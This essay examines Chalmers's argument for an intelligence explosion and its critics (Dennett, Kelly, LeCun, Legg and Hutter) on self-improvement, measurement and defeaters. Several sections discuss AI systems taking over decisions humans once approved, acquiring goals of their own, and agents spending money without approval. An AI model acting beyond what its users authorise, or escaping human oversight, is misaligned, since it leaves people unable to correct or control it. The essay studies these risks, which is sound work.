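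Existing measures of AI have this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating another player. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, and therefore exponentially in strength. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. Other changes of scale make an even bigger difference. As a machine approached perfect reliability, the average time between its mistakes would grow without limit, while its percentage of correct answers would only approach 100.

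Chalmers answers that the argument is interesting only if the scale matches our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough, and if the chosen multiple is large enough to produce something we would reasonably call superintelligence. If a good mathematician and a slightly better one were a hundredfold apart on the scale, the argument would succeed but prove nothing important.

This is a good answer to the charge that the argument is a trick of numbering, because a change of scale cannot change which machines get built. In the example above, 49 generations of steady improvement end with the same machine, whether we give it a score of about 10,700 or about 4.03. But the proportionality thesis is still hard to test. We can judge intuitively that Einstein was more intelligent than most people and far more intelligent than a mouse, but not by what ratio. IQ scores don't provide ratios either, so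 we can't say that someone with an IQ of 150 is 50 per cent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

Economic modellers have a partial remedy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model of AI research, notes that the level of technology "has no natural units", so it relies on ratios that researchers can estimate without choosing units. Ord shows that some conclusions also hold on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Neither remedy shows how many steps separate the most intelligent human from superintelligence. Chalmers's alternative version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with specific abilities such as programming, still needs a scale for each ability.

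### Where the chain could break

Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacle" for anything that would stop intelligence from amplifying itself even if every system did all it could. One possibility is an upper limit on intelligence. He grants that physics and the principles of computation may impose one, but he again sees little reason to think humans are near it.

That reply supports the second premise more strongly than it supports this step. A limit would undermine the second premise only if it fell almost exactly at the human level, whereas a limit anywhere between the most intelligent human and superintelligence would block this step. A limit just above us would be an odd coincidence, but that doesn't mean the limit is as far above us as we are above mice.

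Progress could also stall well below the highest possible intelligence. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than some other kind of program with the same computing power. Training data might also lack information that a system needs in many fields, especially information that people never put into words. The intelligence of successive AI systems would then level off unless one found a different approach.

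A local peak could cause the same kind of stall. Chalmers again appeals to hill-leaping, but he allows that some possible minds might be unreachable by either leaps or small steps. He compares them to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers too large to build from smaller ones with the usual operations of set theory. Hill-leaping also requires a designer to recognise a good place to land. It helps the argument only if this ability improves with intelligence fast enough to keep pace with the difficulty, which is the proportionality thesis again.

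Another obstacle is what Chalmers calls failure of takeoff, which is humans' inability to create minds more intelligent than their own. He answers it with his arguments for the first two premises. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument for a more general failure, that no machine working alone can design one more intelligent than itself. It measures a machine's intelligence by the computable ordinals the machine knows, which are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. A designer presumably knows its creation's code and knows that the creation's mathematical claims are true. From this, the designer can work out an ordinal larger than any its creation knows, so it is more intelligent by this measure.

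The result depends heavily on that measure and on how much the designer knows. The developers of today's neural networks, for example, do not know that all the mathematical statements the networks produce are true. The paper also describes how two collaborating machines could avoid this result. Each would write part of a new machine's code and keep it secret from the other, so neither would know the whole code.

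Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In response, he mainly argues that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what gets designed. He suggests that Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He infers that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence could well lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent.

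The example is suggestive, but it compares two people at a single moment. Turing came early to a new field, and an equally talented successor might have found the remaining problems harder. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly objects that such evidence supports the thesis only at particular points. The example also concerns design ability, which may not increase in proportion to intelligence. Walsh, too, distinguished being intelligent at a task from being able to improve one's intelligence at it.

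Rising resource requirements are harder to classify. If each generation took twice the resources of the one before, the 49th would need about 280 trillion times as much as the first. Chalmers treats a shortage of resources as a defeater. He acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for this reason, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of greater-than-human AI. But if better minds inevitably take far more resources to design, it would be more natural to say that the proportionality thesis is false. Classifying this requirement as a defeater would save the argument, but only by excluding one of the most likely reasons for it to fail.

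### The speed explosion

In a mailing-list post in November 1996, the economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote one of the mildly sceptical articles in the 2012 symposium, raised the problem of diminishing returns. He suggested that becoming more intelligent might get harder so fast that more intelligent beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that faster computers would be enough, even without greater intelligence.

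Computing power was then doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky imagined that the researchers responsible ran on computers, and that each doubling took them two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing power would become infinite four years after machines matched human researchers.

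The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had reached a similar result a decade earlier with a different model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that people spend a fixed sum each year on machine researchers, and that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers working on it. He wrote this as two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, with the human community alone counting as 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; R is the rate of spending; and A is set so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Each year's spending adds researchers, who increase the computing power that a dollar buys the next year. If R is enough to add researchers equal to a tenth of the human community each year at the starting price, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff wrote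 that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he predicted only that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had given no reason to expect each doubling to keep taking two years of thinking time. Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence, as does the AI researcher Marcus Hutter in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). By Chalmers's criteria, a speed explosion alone would not produce superintelligence, although he thinks great speed combined with a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects.

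Hanson's point about doubling times is more damaging. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the one before, the extra work would exactly cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two calendar years. A speed explosion therefore needs its own version of the proportionality thesis, and appealing to speed does not avoid the problem.

Chalmers uses speed mainly to explain why superintelligence might come soon after greater-than-human AI. He imagines that every two years of thinking time, a machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. He adds that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. The design cycles would soon become absurdly short, with the 20th lasting two minutes and the 49th less than a quarter of a microsecond.

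Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the design cycles shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Cycles of 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on shrink towards zero, but their total length still grows without limit. He also thinks cycles probably have a minimum length, since improving an AI can involve anything from rewriting a short program to developing new chip-making equipment.

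A minimum cycle time would rule out infinite intelligence but not superintelligence. Suppose no cycle in Chalmers's example could be shorter than a month. The first five cycles would take just under four years and the other 44 a month each, so the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise would take about seven and a half years. That is well within the decades Chalmers allows, if the gains stay at 10 per cent.

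### Good's argument applied to teachers

During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers that the same reasoning might apply to education. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion" that left present-day education far behind.

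Few people would expect this to happen, yet the parody has the same form as Good's original argument. Chalmers suggests two reasons the parody might fail. First, it isn't clear that any simple extension of existing teacher training would produce a superteacher. Second, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, especially as they approach the limits of what a human brain can do.

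A teacher has to work with the brain a pupil already has, whereas the designer of an AI can change its size, its speed and the way it learns. Teachers must also start again with every pupil. Solomonoff noted that although the first very intelligent machine might be expensive to train, people could copy its memory to the next one at little cost. A new generation of machines could therefore begin with everything the previous one had learned.

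Because of these differences, the most obvious reasons that teaching levels off don't apply to AI design, but AI design could level off for other reasons, such as better designs becoming harder to find. The parody shows that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably". His conclusion requires each designer to improve on the last by enough, for enough generations, and this doesn't follow from the fact that making better designers is one of the things designers do.

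If the proportionality thesis holds for that long, greater-than-human AI will lead to superintelligence unless a defeater prevents it, even if intelligence has an upper limit beyond that level. Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the symposium's commentators had focused on it.

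## Dennett's objection that what is possible may not be worth building

Dennett objected that people have little reason to build the machines Chalmers described, and good reasons not to. He did not dispute the proportionality thesis. He developed the objection in an essay for Edge in 2015, in the book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), in a 2019 essay called "What Can We Do?", and in the Brooklyn debate.

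In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), Dennett compared the idea of AI overtaking its creators to an urban legend, frightening and just plausible enough for people to pass on. He listed Chalmers among the converts to the idea. By 2019 he was more willing to grant its plausibility. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Wired's adaptation of "What Can We Do?", Dennett (2019) called general AI "possible in principle but not desirable". He added that artificial agents could in principle be as autonomous and as able to improve themselves as any person. This concedes quite a lot to Chalmers, whose argument starts from machines that can do what human designers do.

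### The cost of building a mind

Dennett's two reasons for not bridging the Atlantic, its cost and its foolishness, each had a counterpart in what he said about AI.

Dennett illustrated the effort required with Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Watson took many person-centuries of work and used thousands of times more energy than a human brain. In Brooklyn he estimated that Watson was "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI. In the Wired essay, he wrote that turning Watson into an agent with its own purposes and plans would be like turning a pocket calculator into Watson.

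He also thought that people underestimate brains. He told Brockman's audience that he had started out with the model of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which each neuron is a simple logical switch. The brain has since turned out to be orders of magnitude more complicated. It has 86 billion neurons, and other cells, called glia, may also be important to thinking. If they are, he said, neuroscientists have been studying the telephone system and ignoring the people talking on it. Even viruses might influence how the brain works.

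This is one of the few parts of Dennett's case that bears directly on whether human-level AI is possible in practice. It counts against the second premise of the emulation argument, that people will be able to copy a brain within centuries. But Chalmers had already allowed a century for unknown details inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout. Dennett also gave no reason to think that glia or viruses would be impossible to simulate. Having to simulate them would delay emulation and make it more expensive.

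The complexity of brains matters much less if AI does not have to copy them, and Dennett himself thought AI did not have to. In the 2015 essay, he attributed the then-recent breakthroughs in AI largely to researchers turning away from human thought processes and using computing power to extract patterns from data. Watson was also a poor guide to what this approach would cost. Chalmers pointed out during the debate that Watson was basically knowledge engineering, in which people supply a program with a large store of information and ways to use it. The excitement in AI, he said, was about machine learning. Systems built by machine learning have since gone far beyond Watson.

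### Tools, not colleagues

Dennett thought it would be foolish to make a conscious artificial mind, even if it were cheap. He said there are already plenty of conscious agents, and the artificial ones would be "not so wonderful". He wanted "smart tools", not "artificial colleagues". He used "colleague" to mean someone who can share the authorship of a decision and be morally responsible for it.

He once asked his students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not as a stand-in for its owner. The difficulty is not in getting the robot to understand the clauses or hold a pen. A contract depends on there being some penalty for breaking it, and Dennett could not see what the penalty would be:

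- Locking up the robot would barely inconvenience it, unless its makers had given it a desire to roam that it could not switch off.
- Dismantling it would not kill it, because its owners could load the same software and memories into another machine.

Like Superman, the robot would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Dennett thought human morality would change in the same way if people could make weekly backups of themselves. Someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday, be restored on Sunday from Friday night's backup, and watch a video of the dive.

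This is a good argument against giving such machines legal personhood, but it has no bearing on how intelligent they could be. A machine that nobody could punish might still do better science than any human, and Chalmers's definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence do not require a machine to keep promises.

Dennett wanted people to build something more like oracles, with no personality, no fear of death and no feelings to hurt. Their answers would be mostly but not entirely true. He proposed licensing the people who operate them, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a licence, an operator would have to pass a sort of inverted Turing test by finding the system's weaknesses. He wanted makers to face heavy penalties for overlooking flaws, and he thought humanlike touches in how a program presents itself should be condemned as false advertising.

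In the debate, Chalmers described Dennett's vision as one in which a superintelligent AI might tell people how to get to Mars, and they would then decide whether to follow its advice. A world that followed Dennett's slogan could therefore contain a superintelligence, provided that it only gave advice.

Chalmers considered machines of this kind in 2010 and saw two problems. The best route to high intelligence might produce systems with goals whether or not their makers intended it. And a world with only advisers was unlikely to stay that way, because sooner or later someone would make an AI with abilities like ours, if only by emulating a brain. He still thought systems without goals might be a useful first step.

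### Competence without comprehension

Dennett was confident that machines could remain tools partly because of his account of how minds evolved. He argued that an organism can do something extremely well without understanding it, which he called "competence without comprehension". According to The New York Review of Books' review of his 2017 book, he thought this was true of bacteria and trees, and also of most of what people do to stay alive.

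Dennett gave an example in Living on Earth's *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), a radio interview about the book. Some termite mounds look remarkably like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had blueprints and gave orders to subordinates, while the termites have no architect or leader, and none of them knows what it is building. Dennett credited Charles Darwin with showing that a mindless process can design living things, and Turing with showing that a mindless machine can do calculations that people had previously done.

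The book's last chapter, which Tufts University lists as "The Age of post-intelligent design", extends this account to the future. People now use machine learning and other quasi-evolutionary methods to find answers they could not have worked out themselves, and often can't tell how the resulting system reached them. Dennett expected computers to become steadily more competent, but according to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, he doubted that they would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lack the autonomy and social practices through which humans acquired it.

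The same theory makes it hard to argue that machines could never understand anything. Dennett told Living on Earth that comprehension is "layers and layers" of competence, with no single moment when understanding begins. He pointed out that each neuron in Gaudí's head was as clueless as a termite. If enough clueless parts in the right arrangement can understand a cathedral, then the cluelessness of today's programs, or of their parts, is no evidence that machines will never understand. Since Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, a machine with enough competence would count as superintelligent even if it comprehended nothing.

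### Russell's question about goals without consciousness

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent Dennett a question, which Brockman read out. Russell wrote that Dennett seemed to divide AI systems into conscious beings and tools, but that there might be a middle ground. A program could have explicit goals in the real world, and be as good at achieving them as AlphaGo is at winning at Go, without being conscious. Russell asked whether such programs would gradually become conscious as they became more capable, and how to avoid that.

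Dennett accepted that there could be programs of this kind. He thought human consciousness depends on the ability to examine one's own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He believed that no other animal could do this, and that a machine could achieve a great deal without it. The machine could even work out what causes what, using mathematical methods developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It would look as if it were consciously testing hypotheses, but it would not have to be conscious.

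With this answer, Dennett gave up most of his possible case against superintelligence. He objects to artificial colleagues because we already have enough conscious beings, because these ones could resent how we treat them, and because they could not take responsibility. The first two objections do not apply to a program that pursues goals without being conscious. The third does, and it is a reason not to trust the program with important decisions, but it does not show that the program would be less capable. Chalmers needed only this kind of program. He defined an autonomous system as one with a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and said this was "enough to get the party going".

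In a later answer, Dennett quoted a definition of intelligence that the psychologist Guy Claxton had adapted from Jean Piaget: "knowing what to do when you don't know what to do". A really intelligent creature thinks about a problem that neither evolution nor training has prepared it for, and Dennett said this requires the same recursive self-examination. If he was right, a superintelligence might have to be conscious in his sense after all, and his reasons for not building conscious agents would apply to it. But in the same answer he said that a creature could get all the benefits of testing ideas before acting on them "completely unconsciously". He did not explain how the two remarks fit together.

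### Clark on machines that act in order to learn

The philosopher Andy Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, observed that both men had mostly discussed rather passive systems, which people train on large amounts of data to do one thing well. He thought they had left out what he calls epistemic action, in which animals act to get better information. A chicken bobs its head to judge depth, and a person entering a dark room turns on the light to find something in it.

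Clark suggested giving a machine a very general aim, such as reducing the errors in its predictions as it deals with the world. To predict well, it would have to discover what the world contains and seek out what it didn't know. In a comment on the debate, which Deric Bownds's MindBlog quotes, he said that such "active AIs" would form goals and sub-goals of their own. He believed that only machines of this kind might end up conscious in a way we could recognise. He worried about them most, but he also most wanted to see them, because they would be real explorations of the space of possible minds.

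Clark's comment raises a difficulty for Dennett's oracles. If a machine has to act on the world to understand it well, a system that only answers questions may fall well short of superintelligence, and anyone who wants to go further will have to let it act. Clark did not show that understanding requires action, and a passive system can learn a great deal from records of other people's experiments. But it can't choose the next experiment, and there may be no records on questions that nobody has investigated.

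### The nearer danger

Dennett worried much more about machines that are not very intelligent. The real danger, he wrote in 2015, is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He expected people to hand over this authority gradually, because each step makes sense when they take it. People use calculators instead of doing long sums on paper, for example, and satellite navigation instead of reading maps. He imagined a version of Watson that diagnosed illness better than any doctor. Using it, he argued, would be morally obligatory, and a doctor who overruled it would be "asking for a malpractice suit".

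Dennett saw two risks in this. One was that people would lose their own skills and be helpless if the machines stopped working. He thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society in a few days. The other was that people would credit the machines with understanding they didn't have. When he worked on the robot Cog, he took a teaching assistant to see it. Its arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to its shoulder, but when she shook its hand she screamed "It's alive!" because it moved so smoothly.

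Dennett thought alarm about superintelligence distracted people from these problems, and he had made a similar complaint in *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, his contribution to the 2012 symposium. Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands free to think about the internet. He was right, and Dennett's warning is compatible with every premise of his argument. If a crash destroyed society, it would be one of the disasters Chalmers already counts as defeaters.

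### Incentives to take people out of the loop

In Brooklyn, Chalmers called Dennett's plan "a beautiful vision" but doubted that it was realistic. Dennett wanted all AI to work like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driver to follow it. Tesla's cars had long done the same. Then the company added a feature that let the car follow the route itself, steering and changing from one motorway to another. The feature did not work on ordinary city streets, and the driver could still stop the car or change the destination, but within a small domain, a tool that had given advice now acted on it.

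Chalmers expected the same to happen wherever speed matters. An army might at first use AI only to help soldiers identify targets. But in a serious war, the side that waited for a human to approve each shot would be at a disadvantage. He thought the incentives would be just as strong in the stock market, and even in science.

Dennett agreed that the issue was real and important. He said that we don't want machines to have that much autonomy, a word he treated as a synonym for free will, but he did not argue that the incentives were weaker than Chalmers supposed. If market pressure made autonomous AI inevitable, he added, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". He also feared that people would give machines "more autonomy than they can handle".

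Dennett's example of the doctor supports Chalmers. If overruling the machine is likely to end in a lawsuit, the doctor will learn to approve whatever it recommends, and the hospital will question whether the approval is worth paying for. In 2015 Dennett described how people give up control through a series of sensible steps, but his 2019 argument relied on people stopping before the last step.

The comparison with the bridge fails for a similar reason. Half a bridge across the Atlantic is useless, so nobody will start one without deciding to pay for the whole thing. But each improvement in AI can be sold as soon as it works, and the proceeds can pay for the next. A series of companies could therefore reach superintelligence without anyone having judged superintelligence itself worth the cost.

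### Refusal as a defeater

Chalmers divides defeaters into two types. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people, or the machines themselves, could create more intelligent systems but don't want to, or in which someone stops them. Dennett's argument from cost, if it succeeds, describes a situational defeater. His argument that it would be foolish to make conscious agents describes a motivational one, although it applies to superintelligence only if a superintelligence would have to be a conscious agent.

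In his 2010 paper, Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, so Dennett's general line of objection was the one he took most seriously. But he was not sure that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to stop the work, because stopping it would only make another country more likely to get there first. In Brooklyn, he summed up their attitude as "better American superintelligence than Chinese superintelligence".

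A refusal to build superintelligence works only if everyone who could build it refuses, for as long as they are able to build it. The Atlantic will stay unbridged without such an agreement, because no country would gain by bridging it first.

### Agents and a proposed ban in 2026

Commercial products have since moved in the direction Chalmers predicted. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send emails and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user has connected. Both Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, appeared in 2026.

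So companies compete to offer machines that act for people when the stakes are low and it saves them trouble. This is good evidence for Chalmers's claim about incentives in commerce, but weaker evidence about war or medicine, where mistakes are far more serious. The agents also still work for their users, who choose which accounts to connect.

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence shows that there is also some motivation to stop. If it became law and people obeyed it, it would be a motivational defeater of the kind Chalmers calls active prevention. Dennett objected to artificial agents but not to oracles, however intelligent, whereas the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so it would also forbid a superintelligent oracle. An American law would not bind other countries, however, which was the worry at West Point. The bill's sponsors also evidently don't share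 Dennett's confidence that superintelligence, like a bridge across the Atlantic, will go unbuilt without a law against it because it isn't worth building.

Dennett's warning about misplaced authority has held up better than his forecast. An agent that buys something for its user enters into a contract, but only on that person's behalf. Dennett excluded this case from the puzzle he set his students. The agent can't be punished or held to a promise, so it has not become a colleague. Dennett had hoped that people would stay in charge of decisions if machines remained tools, but these tools can spend money without anyone approving the purchase. If one makes a bad decision, responsibility still has to fall on the user or the company, even though neither made it.

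## Whether "more intelligent" can be defined for minds unlike ours

Dennett's one objection to the argument for superintelligence, made in his 2012 article, was about measurement. As Chalmers summarises it, any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. If so, a machine could score far above every human without being more intelligent in any sense that applies to both.

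This can happen with IQ tests, which work for people partly because nobody has a separate mental mechanism for each type of question. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a program could consist entirely of such mechanisms, with one algorithm for continuing number sequences, another for matching shapes, and so on. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

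Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so a machine far ahead of us on it would still be enormously significant. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise. His first reply is good if we directly measure the abilities we value. If a machine made scientific discoveries that no person could make, it would hardly matter that "scientific discovery" is a human category. The reply is poor if we use a test as a stand-in for those abilities, because nobody cares about IQ scores for their own sake.

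### Kelly's missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected more broadly that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He was attacking graphs like the one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which place small animals, ordinary people and geniuses along a single line, as if intelligence were like loudness in decibels.

Kelly compared this line to the old idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have, so a more accurate picture is a disc with every living species on its rim. He thought there was no ladder of intelligence either. Nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human.

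Kelly, like Chalmers, imagines human minds in one corner of a large space of possible minds. But he expects machines to be different from us, not above us, just as an aeroplane, with its fixed wings and propellers, flies in a way no animal does. He predicts that machines will beat us in many dimensions but that no single machine will do everything better. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind designed to do everything will lose to specialists. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

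Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, but a machine may have far more resources than a brain. If a person has a thousand mental abilities and can use the whole brain for each, a machine with a million times the brain's resources could divide them equally among those abilities and still give each one the equivalent of a thousand brains. More resources don't guarantee more ability, but the need for trade-offs doesn't show that humans must remain better at something. A machine could also contain many specialized systems and choose between them.

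If one superior ability were enough to make a comparison meaningless, we couldn't meaningfully call humans more intelligent than squirrels, which have a better memory for acorns. Kelly might accept that. But people can clear a forest for reasons no squirrel could understand, and a squirrel's memory doesn't help it stop them. If machines had the same advantage over us, it would matter little whether we called them "more intelligent" or merely "different".

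### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He called people's belief that their own intelligence is general an illusion. His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because we can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

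Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that human brains come close to this. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

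LeCun and three colleagues answered a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". Even Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better.

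The paper proposes replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do, and could also do useful things we can't. This is close to what Chalmers means by greater-than-human AI, and in some ways more demanding. So LeCun's view that general intelligence doesn't exist is not an argument against superintelligence. If anything, his chess example supports the possibility of superintelligence, because it shows that people can fail to notice how far they are from the best possible performance.

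The weak point of the new definition is the word "important". For now, humans will have to decide which tasks are important, even though Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions for treating human abilities as the standard. Dennett's objection therefore applies to their definition too, and so does Chalmers's answer.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, every method of learning or searching does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally, so no method is the best for every problem.

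A small example shows why. A predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to guess the third. If it always guesses that the third digit will match the second, it is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and wrong for 001, 010, 101 and 110. The opposite rule also gets four of the eight strings right. No rule can do better, because each opening pair occurs in two strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1.

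Now let 1 stand for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one, in a place where the weather stays the same from one day to the next 70 per cent of the time. The first rule is right 70 per cent of the time and the opposite rule 30 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the eight strings are no longer equally likely.

Counting all possible problems equally gives nearly all the weight to worlds without any pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a hundred binary digits can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. In a world made of the remaining strings, nothing could learn anything, and a human would predict no better than a mouse or a coin toss. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that no machine could be more intelligent than a human must therefore also deny that humans are more intelligent than mice.

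The theorem does show that an intelligent system must rely on some regularities and will do badly where they don't hold. But every system we might want to compare operates in the same universe, with the same physical regularities. If a machine did better than us throughout this universe, it wouldn't matter that it would do worse in hypothetical universes with different regularities.

### A formula for universal intelligence

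Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one sentence, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is almost the definition that Chalmers gave in Brooklyn. They then turned it into a formula:

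Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the *agent*, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an *environment*, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess, for example, could be an environment that gives a reward for winning.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It is always between 0 and 1.
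- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

The sum Υ(π), or "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence. Suppose one agent gets the full reward of 1 in an environment with a 20-bit description and nothing elsewhere. Its score is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A second agent gets half the reward in an environment with a 5-bit description and nothing elsewhere. Its score is 1/64, 16,384 times as high.

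The formula therefore gives higher scores to agents that can exploit simple patterns in many settings than to those that master one complicated task. Legg and Hutter calculate that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would rank below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them. This is because the basic program can learn a little about almost anything, whereas Deep Blue would be helpless even at chess if someone changed the rules.

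Weighting environments by simplicity builds in Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58. If both continuations counted equally, nobody could do well at such questions. Legg and Hutter reply to the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that their measure doesn't count all environments equally.

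### The top of the scale and the choice of machine

Universal intelligence has a maximum. The agent that reaches it, which Hutter named AIXI, considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that agents a computer can run can score as close to AIXI as one likes. One such agent stores a list of what AIXI would do in every possible situation, up to a point after which rewards hardly count, although the list would be absurdly large.

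The maximum score creates a problem for Chalmers's idea that superintelligence is a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. No agent can score above 1, so if humans scored more than 0.01, nothing could score a hundred times as much. Humans could still be far from the limit in the ordinary sense. An agent that failed at half of its tasks would score about half as much as one that failed at one in a million, but it would fail 500,000 times as often. We also don't know where humans are on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that we might not score especially highly, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing information from our senses.

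The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. A description that is short on one machine may be longer on another, so changing the machine changes the weights. Legg and Hutter knew this could alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter showed how much an unrestricted choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI, as defined by one machine, takes some first action. In one possible environment, that action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. One can then choose a new reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets 99 per cent of the total weight. Measured with the new machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different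 action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter used a similar method to show that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Their examples depend on machines built to favour one bizarre environment, and they call these machines unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the formula does not rank all possible minds neutrally. This undermines the claim that the measure is independent of human choices more than the idea that one mind can be more intelligent than another. People who compare real systems cannot reasonably give 99 per cent of the weight to a world that punishes one particular first move. They will disagree about, say, how much mathematics should count compared with persuasion, but the range of disagreement is much smaller.

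### Learning efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of measure in 2019. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This measure accounts for how much a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from those it has already met. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, but one learns from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

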